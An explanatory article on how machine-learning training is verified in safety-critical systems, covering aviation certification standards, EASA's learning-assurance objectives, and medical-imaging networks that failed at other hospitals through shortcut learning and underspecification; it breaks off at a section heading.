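# Verifying the training of machine-learning models in safety-critical systems

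## How a network learns its function, and why ordinary software testing does not settle what it does

In machine learning, a computer produces software by adjusting a general-purpose formula until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers use it for tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write by hand, typically recognising objects in pictures. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Aircraft, trains, cars and many medical devices contain such systems, and before one enters service its makers have to show that the software does what it should. Engineers developed the established methods of showing this for programs that people write line by line. A machine-learning model gets most of its behaviour from data and from the procedure that fitted it to the data, so evidence about the finished code leaves much of that behaviour unverified. Verifying the training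 means gathering the missing evidence about the data and the fitting procedure.

A camera in the nose of a hypothetical aircraft photographs the taxiway ahead in greyscale, at 100 by 100 pixels, and software must classify each image as "obstacle" or "clear". The software is a neural network, which is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer outputs the classification.

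The *intended function* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the system has to compute over its operating conditions. For the taxiway camera, it pairs every picture the camera could take on a taxiway with the right answer. The stated range of operating conditions is the *operational design domain*, or ODD. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), defines the ODD as a description of the input space for which developers are to design the component's behaviour. For the taxiway camera, it might read "paved taxiways, day and dusk, dry or wet, no snow". The *learned function* is the mapping that the trained network actually computes. It gives an answer for every possible picture, including pictures with snow, and nothing in the network marks the answers to pictures outside the ODD.

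### From pictures to weights

Training begins with collecting pictures, and the typical error here is a gap or a skew in the data. If nobody photographed wet taxiways at dusk, the data contain no examples of them. If most pictures with obstacles came from one airport, features of that airport will help to predict the label. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of an aerospace industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), illustrates the danger with a military classifier that supposedly told enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs. The essay it cites for this story is titled *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, so the anecdote should carry little weight, though skewed data can cause this kind of error whether or not the story is true.

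People then label each picture with the right answer. They make mistakes, and they also have to decide cases that the requirements never mention, such as whether a plastic bag or a flattened traffic cone is an obstacle. Two labellers may decide the same case differently, even when both are careful. AVSI asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian or a car would even be.

The developers divide the labelled pictures into a *training set*, which they use to fit the weights, a *validation set*, which they use to choose between candidate models, and a *test set*, which they use to measure the final model. (Usage varies. In AVSI's scheme, developers use "test" data to check the trained design and "verification" data to check the code on its target hardware.) A careless division makes later measurements unreliable. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart in one video are nearly identical,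 so if one lands in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, the final score partly measures memorisation.

Developers next choose a model, which at this stage is a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights. The family may not contain any function close to the intended one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, railway and car industries, defines the approximation error as the distance from the intended function to the closest function in the family.

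The developers also choose a loss, a formula that scores how wrong an answer is. A common one is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. A confident right answer (*p* = 0.9) scores about 0.1 and a confident wrong one (*p* = 0.01) scores about 4.6. This formula penalizes a missed obstacle and a false alarm equally, although the two are hardly equivalent on a taxiway. Unless the developers weight them differently, one fewer false alarm can offset one more missed obstacle in training.

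Optimisation is the step that people usually have in mind when they say "training". Write *h*(*x*; θ) for the network's output on picture *x* with weights θ, and *y* for the label. The computer works out the average loss over the *n* training pictures,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

finds the direction in which L rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. It repeats this many thousands of times, normally on small batches of pictures. Two further distances open up here, in the terms of Delseny and colleagues. The training set is only a sample, so the function that fits it best is generally a little way off the best function in the family: that is the estimation error. And the procedure may stop at weights that do not even fit the sample as well as possible, which is the optimisation error. The distance between the learned function and the intended one is at most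 the sum of all three. In the textbook account they pull against each other, since a richer family brings the first down and, for a fixed amount of data, tends to push the second up.

Human mistakes also introduce faults. In the white paper's example, someone starts all the weights at zero, so every unit in a layer receives the same corrections and the units never become different. The white paper's working group tried to trace such faults from each engineering choice to the safety of the whole system. They found this intractable in practice and instead traced the faults to intermediate properties such as robustness.

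Developers usually train dozens of networks, with different layouts and settings, and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. That score overstates the chosen network's accuracy. Suppose 100 candidates are each right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, and the validation set holds 1,000 pictures. The best of them will score between 96 and 97% by luck alone. The test set is there to correct for this, but it works only while nobody uses it to make choices. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) therefore propose giving the test set to a separate quality or certification team and keeping it from the developers. Even then, two networks trained on the same pictures can get the same test score but behave differently in the field, which is known as underspecification.

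Finally, the network has to fit on the aircraft's computer, which is much smaller than the machines that trained it. Engineers may round each weight from 32 bits to 8, remove weights that seem to contribute little, and translate the network into another programming language. After these changes, a picture that scored 0.51 for "obstacle" can score 0.49. Strictly, the aircraft runs a different function from the one the developers trained. Agogino and colleagues therefore want evidence of performance for the model during development, for the finished model, and for its executable version.

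### What conventional assurance relies on

Aviation has the most explicit routine for ordinary software, centred on DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software follow to satisfy regulators. As AVSI describes it, engineers first assess how severe the failure of a function would be and assign an assurance level from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), which determines how rigorous the development must be. They then refine the requirements from aircraft to system to software to code, and test in the opposite direction, from single routines to the complete system, checking each part against its requirements. This process is called the V-model because a diagram of it forms a V. Engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

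To measure structural coverage, engineers run the tests they derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code executed. A part that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. At level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a rule sounds a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up, three tests satisfy the criterion: low with gear up, low with gear down, and high with gear up.

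Testers can leave the rule untested at 217 feet because anyone reading the code can see that 217 and 218 feet take the same path. Together, the tests, the traces and the code's readable structure support the claims that the code does what the requirements state and that it does nothing else.

A trained network has no such structure. An inspector can find out why the rule above contains 500, but not why a weight in layer six is 0.0373. Durand and colleagues give three reasons why weights cannot be traced to requirements. A network may have millions of weights, and different subsets are active for different inputs, so nobody can isolate the effect of one. Their values come from example data, whereas a constant in a conventional flight controller comes from physics or a requirement. The intermediate layers also build up representations that people cannot read.

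Coverage fails for a different reason: it measures the code that runs a network rather than the function the network has learned. That code is short. It multiplies, adds, replaces negatives with zero and goes on to the next unit. It contains hardly any branches, and any ordinary picture sends some sums above zero and others below, so one picture exercises nearly every line. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer state in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can yield 100% coverage. AVSI compares measuring coverage of this code to judging the systems that run on a hypervisor (a program that runs other operating systems) by measuring coverage of the hypervisor.

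Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks. One proposal that AVSI reviewed, by Pei and colleagues, measures the share of a network's units that a test set activates. Li and colleagues replied that structural criteria of this kind could be misleading, though AVSI found no evidence in their paper for the stronger claim that the older criteria become completely ineffective on networks. AVSI itself complained that every paper defined its own criterion and offered only some comparisons with others, and that research ranking the criteria in a hierarchy was missing. A more basic difficulty is that units do not correspond to requirements, so activating all of them does not show that the network meets its requirements.

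More testing cannot cover every possible input. The taxiway picture has 10,000 pixels with 256 possible levels each, which makes 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸², possible inputs. A test set of a million pictures covers about 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁷⁶ of them. This fraction exaggerates the problem, since almost all of those inputs look like static and no camera would produce them. But nobody can list the remaining inputs or define exactly which pictures a camera could produce.

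### Untested inputs in ordinary software

Conventional software also has untested inputs. A routine that takes two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, too many to test them all. According to AVSI, engineers assess software's contribution to aircraft safety only qualitatively, without putting a number on its reliability, on the assumption that a rigorous enough process keeps design errors out. Aviation has therefore never had exhaustive testing of conventional software, and requiring it of networks would be a new demand.

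Engineers have better grounds for inferring how conventional software will behave on inputs they haven't tested. One is that they can read the program's branches, as in the landing-gear rule. Delseny and colleagues note that testers could get much further with neural networks if inputs fell into equivalence classes, where any member of a class would reveal the same fault, but that nobody yet knows how to define such classes for a network. Mathematical proof also gives engineers grounds for trusting conventional software. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) describe how avionics developers use Astrée, a program that analyses source code without running it, to prove that C programs of up to a few million lines contain no run-time errors such as overflows or invalid memory accesses. DO-178C and a supplement to it allowed developers to use such methods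 for certification.

Aviation also has a precedent for certifying an algorithm whose behaviour depends on data. Aircraft estimate their position with Kalman filters, which combine a physical model with measured statistics about sensor noise. Delseny and colleagues point out that correct code is not enough for these filters either, and that the industry therefore relies on a standard, DO-229, with detailed rules for the type and number of tests. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a Kalman filter has a handful of inputs and a built-in model of the physics, and the statistics of its environment are well understood. To copy the approach for networks, the industry would need a separate standard for each function.

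Durand and colleagues go furthest in defence of testing. They would treat the network as a black box, as engineers do when they qualify a piece of hardware, and judge it by its measured probability of failure over the ODD, with conventional safety monitors around it. The strength of this argument depends largely on the failure rate that must be demonstrated. If *n* independent trials, drawn fairly from operating conditions, produce no failure, then the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, whatever the network's architecture. In their illustrative hazard table, failing to detect a runway may happen at most once in 10,000 approaches, which would take some 30,000 failure-free trials to show. That is laborious but possible. For a catastrophic failure the table allows one in a billion, which would take three billion trials. AVSI, citing a 1993 analysis by Butler and Finelli,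 considers that level of confidence infeasible to reach by testing alone. Black-box testing can therefore provide much of the safety case for modest targets, provided the trials represent operating conditions, but not for the strictest ones.

### Three separate questions

People often conflate three questions when they argue about whether a network "works": whether the code is correct, whether the data are right, and whether the learned function matches the intended one between the data points.

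Conventional methods can do much to verify the code that carries out a network's multiplications and additions. AVSI concludes that the existing standards remain necessary for networks but are not sufficient. The training data needs checks on labels, formats and missing values, and on whether the pictures cover the operational design domain (ODD) in roughly the right proportions. It also needs requirements that exist independently of the pictures, because a team that treats its data set as the specification has no basis for calling any label wrong. In 2020, AVSI judged that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because nothing guarantees that it is complete or even representative.

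A model can have correct code and good training data and still fail on inputs it has not seen. For example, a program meant to detect obstacles in front of a taxiing aircraft could store every training picture with its label, return the stored label when it meets one of those pictures, and answer "clear" to everything else. It would make no errors on the training set but miss every obstacle in a new picture. A test set would expose this fault. But if the test set has no pictures taken in low sun on a wet surface, it would not expose a model that fails only in those conditions. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's error on the data used in development and its expected error in operation. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that this gap stays below some size.

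### The state of knowledge in 2021, and since

The aviation industry documented many of these problems in 2021. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European body that publish aviation standards, had set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, whose first job was to find out where the existing rules were inadequate. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), issued on 30 April, reviews the standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems and assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine-learning development. The European edition, EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), is also a gap analysis and lists concerns that any future means of compliance would have to address. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, in Aviation Week, reported the conclusion that existing standards were not adequate.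 Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the concerns, several of which relate directly to training: specifications made of data, training sets that may be insufficient, and unintended behaviour that the usual checks are poor at finding.

Academic reviews from the same year suggest that researchers had paid little attention to data preparation. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, collected 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, with an emphasis on transport. They sorted the papers under six headings, none of which was data preparation, although they argued that a specification, which used to apply to code alone, now had to cover the data and the learning process. They also found that no certification method for machine-learning software yet existed. Urban and Miné reviewed only formal methods (mathematical proofs about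 software) and found that the large majority dealt with networks after training. They called training and data preparation "critical but often neglected". The focus on trained networks is understandable, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical object about which one can prove things, and a labelling campaign is not. But the proofs came after the stages at which most of the errors described above can enter.

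These findings describe the situation in 2021, and some are now out of date. European regulators have since drafted objectives for data and for the learning process. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on a method of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the usual assurance was not relaxed for this network. Work on verifying trained networks has also continued. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) documents the sixth round of a contest for verification tools.

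The standard that was supposed to follow from the gap analysis has taken longer. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected a first release in mid-2026, for levels C and D only. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists a committee meeting for 7 December 2026, still shows the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends developing new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

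## Medical-image networks that passed their tests and failed in other hospitals

A network can score well on a test set without computing the intended function if the test images share the peculiarities of the training images. This is easy to observe in medical imaging because many hospitals X-ray the same organs, but in different patients and with different machines. Researchers can therefore train a network on one hospital's images and test it on another's, which is called external validation. Internal validation uses unseen images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

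### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on X-rays from NIH, one on those from Mount Sinai and one on both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. No patient from NIH or Mount Sinai appeared in both the training and the test set.

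They scored the networks by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training pictures | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
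| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a real drop in performance could have gone unnoticed.

In the bottom row, the jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the pooled pictures, even though it did only about as well on each hospital's pictures as the network trained there alone. This happened because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's pictures carried the pneumonia label, against 1.2% of NIH's. In the pooled test set, roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai, but only a fifth of the others did. Ranking every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture, without using any information about the lungs, scores 0.861.

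To use such a rule, a network has to recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH pictures and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and these tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

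This kind of failure is usually called shortcut learning, after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020). A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the function the network is meant to learn. Training favours any feature that lowers the average loss, and the loss formula includes the label but not the reason for it. If the hospital an image came from predicts pneumonia, weights that respond to the hospital lower the loss, as do weights that respond to cloudy lungs.

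The drops in the table could have causes other than a shortcut. Mount Sinai's labels came from a different text-reading program, which counted a picture as positive more readily, and most of its patients were too ill to walk to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had few cases, so the size of the fall there from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be chance.

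Pooling the hospitals' data inflated the detector's internal score but did not necessarily make the detector worse. The joint network also had the highest score in Indiana, though the margins of error overlap. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of the pneumonia-free images in the pooled test set and 77% of those in Indiana.

Training and deploying a network at a single hospital does not fully avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

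### COVID-19 detectors and the marks on the film

In 2020 many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and audited them. Following the published method, they combined 408 radiographs from a collection of COVID-19 cases, gathered from figures in scientific articles and websites, with 112,120 negative radiographs from the NIH. Because the two groups came from different sources, almost any difference in cropping, lettering or posture also distinguished positive from negative images. They built a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to be cleaner, then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other.

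DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks scored above 0.99 on unseen images from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.76 or 0.70 on the other dataset, depending on which one was used for training. Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost about half or more of their apparent skill. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so mismatched labels are an unlikely explanation.

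They then edited the pictures. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative picture raised the negative picture's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive picture's probability fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the marker was not the only thing that affected the prediction. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive pictures, also raised the predicted probability. These edits to individual pictures show that an irrelevant mark can dominate the output, but not how often it does.

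External validation can also miss shortcuts, as DeGrave and colleagues point out. In the Spanish data, 58% of the COVID-19 X-rays were front-to-back exposures, against fewer than 5% of the negative ones. Networks can recognise this projection in new hospitals too, so if doctors there also tend to X-ray COVID-19 patients front to back, the external score stays high. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a detector that relies on the tube could do well in every hospital and still miss the untreated patient in the emergency department.

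Better data collection removes some of these cues. Each hospital should contribute both positive and negative images, so that the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up from 2023, tested four COVID-19 datasets for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other cues that the study did not test for.

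### Ten networks from one recipe

Training with the same procedure and the same data can produce different networks. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* that research groups publish directions for making their models rather than the trained models, and that randomness in training means the same directions can yield a range of models. Developers normally start from random weights and show the network the images in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

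D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what else changes with the random seed. Underspecification means that many functions have close to the lowest achievable expected loss on pictures drawn from the same source as the training data. Training returns one of these functions, and a test set from the same source cannot distinguish it from the rest.

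Their main medical experiment used ten networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. In a stress test, which probes behaviour that the ordinary test set leaves open, the researchers showed the networks pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The ten AUCs varied more on these pictures than on the standard test set. Smaller samples tend to produce more variation, and there were only 287 new-camera pictures against 3,712 standard ones, but the difference remained significant after allowing for that (p = 0.007). On the four familiar camera types, two of the networks also matched each other closely in how well their predicted probabilities fitted the actual frequency of disease, but they clearly diverged on the new one.

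A similar experiment with ten skin-disease networks gave weaker results. Accuracy on particular skin types varied from network to network, but the variation seemed larger than chance would produce for only one type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The medical evidence is fairly thin, since it rests on ten networks and one unfamiliar camera. Their results on everyday photographs are more convincing. Fifty identically designed networks had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's score on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated versions.

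Underspecification differs from shortcut learning. If a shortcut gives the lowest loss on the training source, every well-trained network should use it, and retraining will reproduce the fault. Under underspecification, F* may already include a network that works on the new camera. Nothing in the training procedure favors that network, but a suitable stress test could identify it.

Even within one hospital, a patient's prediction can depend on which network is used. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models with statistically indistinguishable overall performance could give conflicting predictions for the same patient. Larger models disagreed less because they were more accurate.

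### What a larger test set would reveal

More test pictures from the same source shrink the margin of error around a network's score. They can reveal that a network memorised its training data or was chosen because it scored well by chance. They also give developers enough pictures of rare groups to score the network on each group separately; D'Amour and colleagues had only 109 pictures of one skin type.

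More test images from the same sources do not expose a shortcut in the overall score, because the cue predicts the label in the new images too. A million more X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai would mostly have confirmed the score of 0.931. Dividing the existing test set by hospital cast doubt on that score without any new images. This check fails for the COVID-19 datasets because almost all the images from any one source share the same diagnosis, which leaves little to compare within a source.

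Testing a network on images from familiar cameras also cannot show how it will perform on images from an unfamiliar one. Even images from one institution may not all count as coming from the same source. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from a single institution. It scored 0.76 on the first set, which had supplied its training data, and 0.67 on the second, whose collection continued for eleven months longer.

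A larger test set would rank the ten retinal networks more precisely on familiar cameras, but the photograph experiments suggest that this ranking would poorly predict performance on the new camera. To address underspecification, developers need to vary the test conditions and train several networks to see how much the results depend on the seed.

### New hospitals in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find losses, some as large as those found in 2018. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, published in 2025, tested models on breast images from Emory University and from the company iCAD. Every model did worse than on its original data, and the average AUC for predicting malignancy fell by 0.12, about as much as the joint pneumonia network's AUC fell in Indiana. A systematic review from October 2025, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence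 in radiology*, covered six models with both internal and external results, and all six did worse externally, most of them slightly.

The largest drops in that review were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same pattern after training several network designs and testing each across datasets. The models still detected most disease at new sites but raised more false alarms. AUC fell much less than measures that depend on a chosen threshold, so a study that reports AUC alone can make a model seem to perform more consistently across hospitals than it does. No design was consistently robust, and the size of the drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network.

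Much current work uses foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to a task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 such models for tissue images from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped the images more strongly by centre than by biology. Exposure to more hospitals should help, but these models could still use the centre as a shortcut, although the benchmark does not show that their diagnoses depend on it. *From Adults to Children* (2026), which compares six foundation models with two conventional networks on children's X-rays, describes the behaviour of foundation models under the shift from adults to children as still poorly characterised.

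Retraining on local images seems to help most. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), from a project that tests chest X-ray models across a network of Thai hospitals, reports that local adaptation closed much of the gap in the team's earlier work. But results on an outside dataset need careful reading. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compares entries on a Spanish test set and a small, filtered set of NIH images, and warns that the comparison does not show that the problem of moving between centres is fully solved.

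It is hard to say whether the average loss in performance has shrunk since 2018, because these studies measure different diseases, models and hospitals, but it has certainly not disappeared. Testing has improved more clearly. Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether radiology networks of this kind worked on outside data. By 2025, *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of heart-ultrasound models, described growing calls to test a model at every site before using it there, and to keep testing afterwards.

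### What regulators ask of manufacturers

Medical-device regulators responded in 2021, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's MHRA published ten principles of "good machine learning practice". Three bear directly on training: the data should represent the intended patients; training and test sets should be independent, with attention to patients, equipment and sites as possible links between them; and manufacturers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. Under a strict reading of the independence principle, the pneumonia network's score of 0.931 would have been weak evidence, because its test images came from the training hospitals. The principles set no pass marks and do not specify how many outside hospitals are enough.

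The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators align their approaches, issued final principles for good machine learning practice in 2025. Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), an April draft, relates those principles to the stages of development. The training risks it lists include under-represented groups, labelling errors, inputs unlike the training data and changes in the patient population. It also recommends keeping records that trace training data and model versions. By its own account, it is neither regulation nor guidance. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime would matter more to American manufacturers, but it has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finishing it a priority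 for fiscal year 2027.

Rules on retraining are more developed. Manufacturers have usually sold "locked" models, whose weights stay fixed after release, and significant changes require a new authorisation. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer describes future changes, and the regulator authorises them together with the device. MedTech Dive traces the idea to a 2019 FDA discussion paper. A 2022 law explicitly allowed the agency to accept such plans (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The FDA issued guidance for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version dates from 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

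The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in August 2026. It divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. All changes must stay within the device's original intended use. The protocol specifies the test data, the methods and the acceptance criteria, which should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". If a changed model does not meet the criteria, the manufacturer must not release it.

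Suppose a company wants to retrain its pneumonia detector every year with images from new scanners. Its plan might require each new version to match the old one's sensitivity and specificity at five hospitals that supplied no training data. The company would hold back any version that failed at one of these hospitals and could release the others without a new application. It would probably need a new authorisation to drop a hospital from the test after a failure there, because IMDRF treats most revisions of a plan as changes that affect safety.

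The five hospitals and the pass marks are the company's proposal, however. Plans are optional, the IMDRF text is not binding, and some countries may not accept them at all. The manufacturer selects the data and the measures, and the regulator has to judge whether they are good enough. This matters because retraining can return a different member of F*. A plan that checks only the average score on familiar hospitals could approve a new version that has become worse on one type of camera. Tests by site, camera and patient group would catch much of this, and IMDRF's framework has room for them, but the manufacturer has to think of them. (Europe's aviation regulator has addressed the reproducibility of training more directly.)

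IMDRF also allows plans under which a model changes differently at different hospitals. Such plans would suit the local adaptation that worked in Thailand. But each hospital would then have its own version of the model, and good results at one would no longer be direct evidence about the version at another.

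## What Europe's aviation regulator asks of the training phase

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in the EU, has published what it expects at each stage, whereas medical-device regulators have mostly let manufacturers propose their own evidence about training. Aviation Today (2021) reported on a first preview, which covered only "Level 1" systems, those that help a person decide or act. The 2024 edition, Issue 02 of a concept paper called *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, adds Level 2, in which people and AI systems work as a team. In this edition, EASA sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method that EASA expects to accept.

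Issue 02 is not binding. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, though it may refer to it in individual certification projects. The part that concerns training is *learning assurance*, which consists of planned activities and evidence meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training.

### The W-shaped process

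Learning assurance keeps the V-model of ordinary aviation software and adds a second V to make a W. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed the W-shaped process in a 2020 project, according to the report on their second project (EASA, 2021). The first V goes down from requirements through data management and planning of the learning process to training, then up to verification of the trained network. The second V goes down to putting the network on the aircraft's computer, then up through tests of that version to verification of the complete system. On the way up, the applicant also checks that the earlier verification of data and learning was adequate.

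EASA draws a dotted line across the W. Applicants follow the usual development process above the line and the new objectives below it. They still use the ordinary V for the rest of the aircraft system. Developers will repeat parts of the W many times, since they often have to return to the data after a poor verification result.

### Requirements and the operational design domain

EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the part that contains the network. For the taxiway camera in the earlier example, the operational domain might include day, dusk and rain. The ODD would add factors that matter only to the network, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

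Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines these parameters and traces them to the operational domain. The ODD may be narrower than that domain, for instance if the network performs badly in heavy rain, or, in exceptional cases, wider, if training on a broader range improves performance. One parameter's range can also depend on another's, so the minimum light level might be higher on a wet taxiway than on a dry one. DA-02 calls for requirements on monitoring the ODD in service and on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which matters most when the network's domain is narrower than the system's.

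The applicant also writes requirements for the data's origin, labelling, accuracy, resolution, completeness and representativeness, and for the separation of the data sets (DA-04). Specialists then review the parameters, ranges and interdependencies of the operational design domain (ODD) (DA-07). Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, calls the ODD crucial to the developer's argument. For example, if the ODD omits low sun, a data set without it can count as complete.

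### Checking the data

The applicant collects data according to the ODD, labels them by written rules, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. DM-07 requires checks on the data throughout the process.

*Completeness* means that the data cover the requirements and the ODD. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter intervals, and counting the data points in each box. This works for a handful of parameters, but ten parameters with ten intervals each give ten billion boxes, and a million pictures can fall in at most one in 10,000 of them. EASA's other suggestions include projecting the data onto two or three dimensions and looking for gaps and clusters. Citing its research project on machine-learning approval (MLEAP), it concedes that completeness has to be assessed case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement.

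*Representativeness* means that the data follow the right distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or brightness, applicants can use standard statistical tests to compare the data with the expected distribution. EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. It therefore describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates how probable it is that a data set came from the operating conditions. The function must give high values to data that did and low values to data that did not, which applicants can check without labels. EASA wants applicants to set requirements for such techniques before choosing one, so that they don't pick whichever makes their data look best.

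Completeness and representativeness can conflict. In the gaps-and-clusters method, EASA expects points to fill the plot evenly and suggests thinning out dense clusters. But if snow at dusk makes up 0.1% of real taxiing, a representative data set has only one such picture in a thousand. A developer can resolve this conflict by collecting extra pictures of rare conditions, reporting the error for each condition, and weighting the errors by how often the conditions occur. Issue 02 does not spell out this procedure.

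*Independence* applies to the test set, which EASA says should share no data points with the training and validation sets in safety-related applications. On that wording alone, the pneumonia network's test set from its training hospitals would have passed, and so would a test set of video frames nearly identical to the training frames. DM-07 offers some protection by including, in its list of errors to look for, those that come from using a single source or from using different cameras in development and in operation. It also requires applicants to trace every data set to its source and to show that each operation on the data is reproducible.

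### Decisions before training

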